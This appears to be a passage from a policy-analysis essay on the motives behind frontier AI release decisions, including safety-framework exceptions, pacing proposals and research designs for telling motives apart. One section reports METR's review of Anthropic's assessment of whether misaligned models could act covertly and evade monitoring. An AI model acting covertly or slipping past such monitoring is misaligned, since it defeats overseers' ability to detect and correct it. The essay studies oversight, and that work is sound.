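All three companies wrote the marginal-risk argument into their rules in advance, so a company that later uses it to justify a release is not necessarily inventing an excuse. However, the exceptions make the rules a weaker test of motives, because a company can relax its safeguards under competitive pressure and still follow its framework.

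OpenAI's conditions are the most specific. Suppose its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. The requirement about overall risk is stricter, because OpenAI would also have to show that people with dangerous aims would otherwise have used the rival's model. The marginal-risk formula relies on the same estimate, which proved hard to check, and OpenAI would be making it about its own product.

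OpenAI also followed its framework, at some disadvantage to itself, when it delayed Astra. No rival had released an equally capable model without safeguards, so the delay didn't test the exception for that case. Anthropic has not faced that test either. It wrote in both the February and July versions of its policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones take over, had not yet arisen.

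### METR's check on the evidence

A framework can restrain a company only if somebody would notice when the risk is too high. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It said the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that nobody had found. If they did have one, it said, its precautions were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

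METR examined this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

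The difference matters because developers are trying to make their models more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 2% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If a later model has a 40% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 2%, or 20 times as high. A company that relied on the first result without understanding why it was low could easily assume it also applied to the next model.

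METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods also matters for explaining why the company releases models. If Anthropic would have rated the risk as low even if it were high, the rating cannot be why it went ahead with the release. METR did not claim this, and a team can use weak methods in good faith. But a low rating that happens to be correct is poor evidence that Anthropic would have stopped the release if the risk had been high.

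Anthropic deserves some credit for the review. Its policy requires one only in certain cases, such as when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important details from the public report. Anthropic gave unpublished material to METR, which then published criticism. Outsiders would have had much less to examine under the old policy, so this is evidence that the new approach has benefits.

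### Offers to slow down together

A company that weakens its rules because of its rivals should welcome limits that also bind those rivals. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, leaders of other large AI companies supported a slowdown within two days.

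In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested how to measure one. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he wanted to use perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It comes from a quantity called loss, the average penalty a model receives for its predictions:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 per token gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to go below a shared limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

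Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30 to propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. Anthropic's experience suggests that this provision needs scrutiny, because a company that judges its own safeguards can become confident in them just when it wants to proceed.

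Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

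Some independent evidence supports the objection and suggests that a cap on perplexity could be useful but not enough. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with the same perplexity and found that they still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months at most, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to them, since companies facing a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

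Both companies gave something up to make these offers. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan disclosed the same kind of information in return, as a company in an assurance game might do to build trust. But publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a finished model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. This gap could mean that Anthropic would accept more restraint if its rivals had to accept it too, or that it accepts a two-week wait because the delay does it little harm.

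Many people outside the companies are unconvinced. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the fact that Anthropic had removed its pause commitment. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), an article in The Next Web, noted that the signatories included safety researchers and people who want faster progress. The statement singles out Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make exceptions to their rules based on what rivals do. Singling out Anthropic is reasonable if the complaint is that it claimed to be different, but it doesn't show that its competitors would be more likely to stop.

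Amodei calls Anthropic's effort to move competitors towards better practices a "Race to the Top", and admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the speed, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

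### What each explanation predicts about a revised rule

If cost-benefit reasoning drives these policies, companies should revise them when they learn something new and tighten them as readily as they loosen them. Anthropic partly fits this. It explained its reasons at length, strengthened outside oversight and declared a threshold met when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear. But a company that weighs costs and benefits should also be able to say what result would make it stop, and Anthropic removed its clearest statement of this without replacing it with an equally clear one.

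People who see themselves as careful builders would give up rules that stop them from building before rules that show their care. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, kept its classifiers, and added reports and safety goals. Such people would also tend to see the new rules as an improvement rather than a retreat. Karnofsky did, writing that he was enthusiastic about the new policy and not merely resigned to it. He may be right that it is an improvement, but the identity explanation predicts his enthusiasm either way.

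If momentum drove these decisions, developers would loosen their rules as models approached the limits those rules set, often shortly before a launch. The February and May revisions fit that pattern, but in November Anthropic delayed training even though no rule required it to.

All three explanations predict that a company with close rivals will abandon a promise to pause alone. Its leaders may calculate that pausing alone would achieve little, feel that a careful developer belongs at the frontier, or have customers and investors expecting the next model. The removal of the pause commitment therefore does little to show which explanation is right. The same is true of support for shared limits that are still some way off, since a company can sincerely favour them, enjoy looking responsible and keep launching models as planned in the meantime.

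## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Developers can arrive at the same launch by carefully weighing benefits and harms or by following a schedule that nobody questioned. Researchers can tell the two apart only where the explanations predict different behaviour. The table lists seven tests and what each explanation predicts. Motivated reasoning has no column because it is a way for the other motives to distort an estimate of benefits and harms.

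| Test | Cost-benefit reasoning | Private calculation | Professional identity | Momentum | Action bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision change when a stated input changes? | Yes | Only if profits change too | Seldom, if releasing is part of the role | Early on, but not near the launch | Less readily if the change favours waiting |
| What happens when one reason falls away? | The release stops if the other reasons are too weak | It continues while it pays | A new reason appears | It continues, perhaps with no new reason | It continues |
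| Do bad test results get more re-examination than good ones? | No, unless they are more surprising or matter more | Yes, if they threaten revenue | Yes, if they threaten the self-image | Yes, increasingly as the launch nears | Neither gets much |
| What do launch dates follow? | Safety work, and rivals only where they change the risk | Rivals, contracts and funding | Rivals, even where no revenue is at stake | Dates set earlier and rivals' pace | The first day the product works |
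| When do people write down the public reasons? | Before the decision | Often after | Often after | After | Often after |
| Does a clear lead slow the developer down? | Yes, if waiting reduces the risk | Yes, if waiting costs little | Depends on whether the role prizes care or speed | Partly, since its own schedule remains | No |
| Do firms with the same incentives but different cultures differ? | Only if their evidence differs | No | Yes | Only if their schedules differ | Yes, if their leaders differ in patience |

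### Applying the tests

The first test works best with an input that matters to the public but not to the company's profits. One candidate comes from the model by Landolt and colleagues, in which the benefit of giving defenders a head start depends on how far attackers' AI lags behind defenders' AI, rather than on how capable both are. A company that reasons this way should reconsider a head start when attackers catch up, even if its own sales stay the same. A bad safety result would be a poor choice of input, because a company that cares only about money would also respond to it to avoid lawsuits.

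People who lose one reason for a project may find another in good faith, as some Manhattan Project scientists did when they stayed after Germany's defeat to help end the war with Japan. Researchers can make the test stricter by asking the developer beforehand which of its reasons would be enough on their own. Suppose a company says it is releasing a model only because a rival is about to release one. If the rival cancels and the company launches anyway, now saying it wants to help medical research, it has probably substituted a new reason for the old one.

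A staff survey at Anthropic is an example of uneven re-examination. The company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave answers that implied a higher risk than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model lower. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

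Suppose about a fifth of the employees misunderstood the question, including one of the five who gave worrying answers and two of the 11 who gave reassuring ones. If the company checked only the worrying answers, the number of worrying answers would fall from five to four, but if it checked all 16, the number would rise to six. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence.

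A company can reasonably check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, so the fairer comparison is between surprisingly bad results and surprisingly good ones. If it rechecks a model that suddenly seems harmless as carefully as one that suddenly seems dangerous, it is probably trying to get the answer right. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI acted on encouraging user data and launched despite its testers' unease.

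OpenAI probably had a clear lead when it finished GPT-4 in 2022. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another version of Field and colleagues' interview study, notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing the model. The delay counts against a strong action bias, but it fits both concern for the public and concern for profit, because a leader loses little by waiting and the extra work may also have improved the product. The two motives would lead to different decisions if a leader had some other reason to hurry, such as a large bill about to fall due, because a company that puts the public first should still wait.

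Comparing two firms can isolate the effect of culture only if they have nearly the same rivals, customers and investors. Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors, but they have different owners and different mixes of business. A change of leadership within one company may be a better comparison, since its debts and competitors will be much the same a month later. If the new leaders respond differently to similar test results, finances alone are unlikely to explain the change.

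### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Most of these tests compare several launches. To explain a single launch, researchers can use process tracing, which political scientists developed to study events they cannot repeat, such as wars and elections. The researchers work through the sequence of events, looking for evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not.

A *hoop test* checks for something that must be true if an explanation is right. An explanation that fails is ruled out, but one that passes could still be wrong. For example, the claim that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in response to Sam Altman's code red memo fails because a tester already had the model six days before the memo.

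A weaker claim is that the code red moved the launch forward. This can be true only if OpenAI had previously planned a later date. Sun (2025) relayed a report by The Verge that the company had moved the launch from later in December to December 9. OpenAI launched on December 11 and, as Kahn reported, denied that the code red had determined the date. The weaker claim passes the hoop test if The Verge's anonymous sources were right, and a dated copy of the original schedule would settle whether they were.

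A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true. Such evidence strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it proves little, since most people leave none. Anthropic admitted that it hid Fable 5's limits on AI research partly "to ship quickly". This is a smoking gun for the claim that its wish to launch soon shaped its safeguards, but it does not show why Anthropic wanted to launch soon. A smoking gun for momentum would be a message, sent before testing finished, telling staff that the launch date would not change, whatever the testers found.

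In a hoop test, the evidence might turn up 95% of the time if an explanation is true and 50% of the time if it is false. Finding it roughly doubles the odds in favour of the explanation, while not finding it cuts them to a tenth. In a smoking-gun test, the figures might be 20% and 1%, so finding the evidence multiplies the odds by 20, but not finding it lowers them by only about a fifth.

*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014), a political science newsletter, points out that a smoking gun can confirm one explanation without ruling out others. In an AI launch, for example, a message proving that executives feared a rival would not show that they ignored the benefits to patients.

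### A worked example with odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue for putting numbers on such judgements. They reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing the hoop and smoking-gun labels with probabilities. The method uses Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one explanation ÷ its probability under the other)

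This example uses invented probabilities. An observer starts with even odds on whether a company's releases result from cost-benefit reasoning or from momentum. The company then relaxes a safety rule just before the rule would have stopped a launch. A company that reasons carefully might do this because it has found a fault in the rule, so the observer puts the probability of the change at 0.5 under cost-benefit reasoning. Under momentum, the observer puts it at 0.8. The odds of cost-benefit reasoning against momentum are now 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 to 1, so the evidence favours momentum.

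Later, the same company voluntarily delays a model at considerable cost. The observer gives this a probability of 0.3 under cost-benefit reasoning and 0.1 under momentum, a ratio of 3. The odds become

1 × 0.625 × 3 = 1.875

or 1.875 to 1 in favour of cost-benefit reasoning, a probability of about 65%. Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Version of the example | Odds for cost-benefit reasoning | Probability |
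|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.875 | 65% |
| The delay was cheap, so its probability under momentum is 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Having relaxed the rule, a company driven by momentum is twice as likely to delay | 0.94 | 48% |
| The observer starts at 4 to 1 in favour of momentum | 0.47 | 32% |
| The observer mistakes two reports of one delay for two delays | 5.6 | 85% |

The third and fifth versions involve dependent evidence. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, under each explanation, the delay is equally likely whether or not the company relaxed the rule. That would be false if the company delayed one model partly to quiet critics of the relaxed rule. Observers of AI companies often face this problem, because ten articles about a delay may all rely on the same announcement.

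Adding another explanation can change the result even more. Suppose the observer also considers professional identity, and thinks people who see themselves as careful builders have a 0.8 probability of relaxing the rule and a 0.3 probability of accepting the delay. If all three explanations start out equally likely, identity ends up at 51%, cost-benefit reasoning at 32% and momentum at 17%. The 65% for cost-benefit reasoning in the original example therefore depended on leaving identity out.

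Giving up equity cost Coxon money, and a delay is likewise informative only if it costs the developer money. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to AI models, and found that a leading model's share of revenue falls by about 7% a week as newer models arrive. At that rate, a finished model held back for four weeks would lose roughly a quarter of the market share it would otherwise have earned over its life, since e^(−0.07 × 4) is about 0.76. The net loss would be smaller, because customers would keep buying the company's previous model in the meantime. OpenRouter's customers also switch suppliers unusually easily, so a company with long contracts would probably lose less.

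### A study of launch timing

Researchers could compare many launches to test whether their timing depends on rivals or on safety work. For each launch, they would record the time since a rival's launch, the time between the main safety results and the launch, and how easily outsiders bypassed the safeguards on the first day. If timing depends on safety work, companies should launch when that work is complete, whatever their rivals do. If it depends on rivals, companies should spend less time testing after a rival's launch and release with weaker safeguards.

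A study of structural biologists is a good model for this research. These scientists work out the shapes of proteins and put them in a public databank that scores the quality of each one. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) predicted each project's importance from facts known before it began, such as how many papers other scientists had written about the protein. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were finished over two months faster than those at the 10th, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

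To check whether important proteins were simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups that aimed to cover a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker in those groups, which suggests that competition caused at least part of it. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating experiments, at a total cost that Hill and Stein (2025) estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Researchers studying AI should measure safeguards on launch day, before later repairs hide the effects of haste.

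No comparable group of unhurried developers exists at the frontier of AI, but developers face less time pressure in some AI markets than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes seven months to halve and its share of translation does not fall at all. A company selling a specialised coding model therefore loses more by waiting than one selling a translation model. If rivalry reduces safety testing, it should reduce it more for coding models, after allowing for the greater dangers they may pose.

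Launch dates alone can wrongly suggest that a developer is responding to its rivals. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's top-tier releases came a median of one week after a rival's. Rivals released 22 top-tier models in the 116 weeks studied, so if releases were timed at random, the gap would typically be 3.7 weeks. By that standard, Anthropic appears to follow its rivals. But models of comparable ability, whether top-tier or not, arrive more than once every two weeks, so a launch on a random date would usually follow one within ten days. Anthropic had only eight top-tier releases in the sample, so a few coincidences could explain the pattern.

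Researchers would also need to deal with several confounders, other factors that could produce the same pattern:

- New chips or a conference season can lead several companies to launch at once, even if none is reacting to the others.
- Larger models may take longer both to build and to test.
- Companies hear rumours about rivals' plans, so they may react to a launch before it happens.
- Safety teams may finish when managers tell them to, in which case the launch date determines when safety work ends.

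The last problem is the most serious, because safety work would then appear to determine a release date that managers had already chosen. To rule this out, researchers need the date the company had planned before testing began. Comparing busy periods with quiet ones is also hard, because Zhang and colleagues found only three periods in which no leading model faced a comparable release within two weeks. The US order that took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days was an interruption that no developer chose. Researchers could check whether rivals used those days to test for longer, although OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request complicates the comparison.

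Release dates, prices and sales shares are partly public. Companies hold the planned dates, safety results and approvals, and outside testers know when they received each model. Two proposals would make more of this information available. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks companies to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before launch. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that companies publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it, with the team deciding in advance what the review would cover.

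These figures would show whether testers had time to follow up a bad result. Outside testers given three weeks or less usually cannot rerun failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days.

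Even if companies clearly shortened testing when rivals launched, they might have misjudged those rivals. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that biologists beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they lost some prestige. Yet in a survey of 877 structural biologists described by iSchools, respondents greatly overestimated both the chance of being beaten and the harm it would do. AI executives may make the same mistake. Their forecasts of lost sales, written before each launch, would show whether they had relied on exaggerated estimates or had not calculated the losses at all.

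### A survey experiment

A survey experiment could test the effect of identity more directly. Some AI company employees would first write about a product they were proud of building, others about a danger they had prevented, and the rest about an ordinary working day. Researchers would then ask them to judge fictional launches, randomly setting the chance of a serious safeguard failure at 3% or 8% and placing a rival either a month or a year behind. Each participant would choose to launch, restrict access or wait a month.

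Cost-benefit reasoning predicts that the risk and the rival will affect the choice but the writing task will not. If professional identity matters, people who have just thought of themselves as builders should approve more launches on the same facts. In a second version, participants would estimate the chance of failure themselves from test results. This would show whether identity changes the estimate or what people do with it. Researchers could test momentum by telling half the participants that customers already had the launch date.

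The experiment needs about 385 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 60%. If the 16 people in Anthropic's survey were split into two groups of eight, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 70 percentage points or more.

METR's criticisms of that survey also apply here. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule a higher level of risk in or out, which may have encouraged reassuring answers. The lowest option for the chance that the model could replace a researcher was "less than 50%", so people who thought it was 1% and people who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer. A better survey would use neutral wording, accept any percentage, and follow up with everyone or no one.

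Companies control access to their staff, but an independent university team should hold the answers so that managers can't identify anyone who opposes a launch. The team should also recruit former employees, because those who objected most may have left. The main weakness is that a fictional launch has no real consequences. Few participants will have approved a real one, and some may guess what the writing task is for. The experiment could show that identity can influence such decisions, but not how often it does at actual launches.

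### Sealed forecasts

Real decisions are harder to study, but the test suggested for the self-image theory could become a regular study. In that test, executives write down their reasons and what would change their minds before a model is tested. Each person who approves launches would also record the planned launch date and estimate how likely they would be to delay if the results they had named appeared. An outside body would keep the documents sealed for a year, then open them.

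Suppose executives say they would be 90% likely to delay a release if testers found a general jailbreak within 100 hours, and they give the same odds for similar conditions covering other dangers. If 20 of these conditions are met over several years, about 18 delays should follow. If only six follow, the stated conditions probably had little influence.

Records of what happened instead would help tell the explanations apart. An unrecorded reason for launching would suggest motivated reasoning. Momentum would be more likely if nobody raised the condition at the meeting, and private calculation would be the best explanation if the sealed documents listed an approaching funding round among the reasons.

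Useful cases would accumulate slowly. If five companies each launched a model every two months, and one launch in four met a condition for delay, the study would produce seven or eight useful cases a year. Executives might also choose conditions so extreme that no model would ever meet them, so an independent reviewer should judge beforehand how likely each is to be met. The exercise might also make executives more careful, since people tend to stand by what they have written and signed. That would be good for safety, but the study would then overstate how closely companies normally follow their reasons.

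Existing law secures only part of this record. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety framework, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company can therefore write the justification after it has changed the framework. For five years, developers must keep whatever they redact from their published documents, but researchers have no right to see it. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Researchers would need the companies' cooperation, a court order like those in Musk's lawsuit, or a new law to see the full record.

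### When several causes are each enough

Even complete records might not single out one cause. Suppose a company would launch a model if it expected a profit, if a rival was about to launch, or if it had promised customers a date. When all three conditions hold, removing any one would not stop the launch, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that none mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Comparing launches where only one condition holds can show that each is sufficient, but it can't show which was responsible when all three were present.

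Attempts to divide responsibility by percentages face the same difficulty. In Gan's model, when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest for the commercial prize first eliminates 69% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If labs already take account of the danger they create for each other, removing the contest eliminates only about 19%. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 44% to the contest. This is a reasonable convention, but no observation could show that 44% is truer than 69% or 19%, because the contest and labs' disregard for the danger they create for each other partly reinforce each other.

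Identity and cost-benefit reasoning can also be two steps in the same process. In the hypothetical launch meeting, the head of research's career shaped the 3% estimate that made the launch look worthwhile. A career in security, or new evidence, might have led her to estimate 8% and vote to wait. Her identity and her calculation both caused the decision, so it makes little sense to ask which one did.

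Researchers could still ask whether her career had taught her something true about the risk or merely made her want to believe it was low. To answer that, they would need to know which estimate was better, and catastrophes are too rare to show it. If the 3% and 8% estimates started out equally likely to be right, it would take 57 launches in a row without a serious failure to make her 3% estimate 20 times as likely as the other. At six launches a year, that would take more than nine years, and by then the company would be selling very different models.
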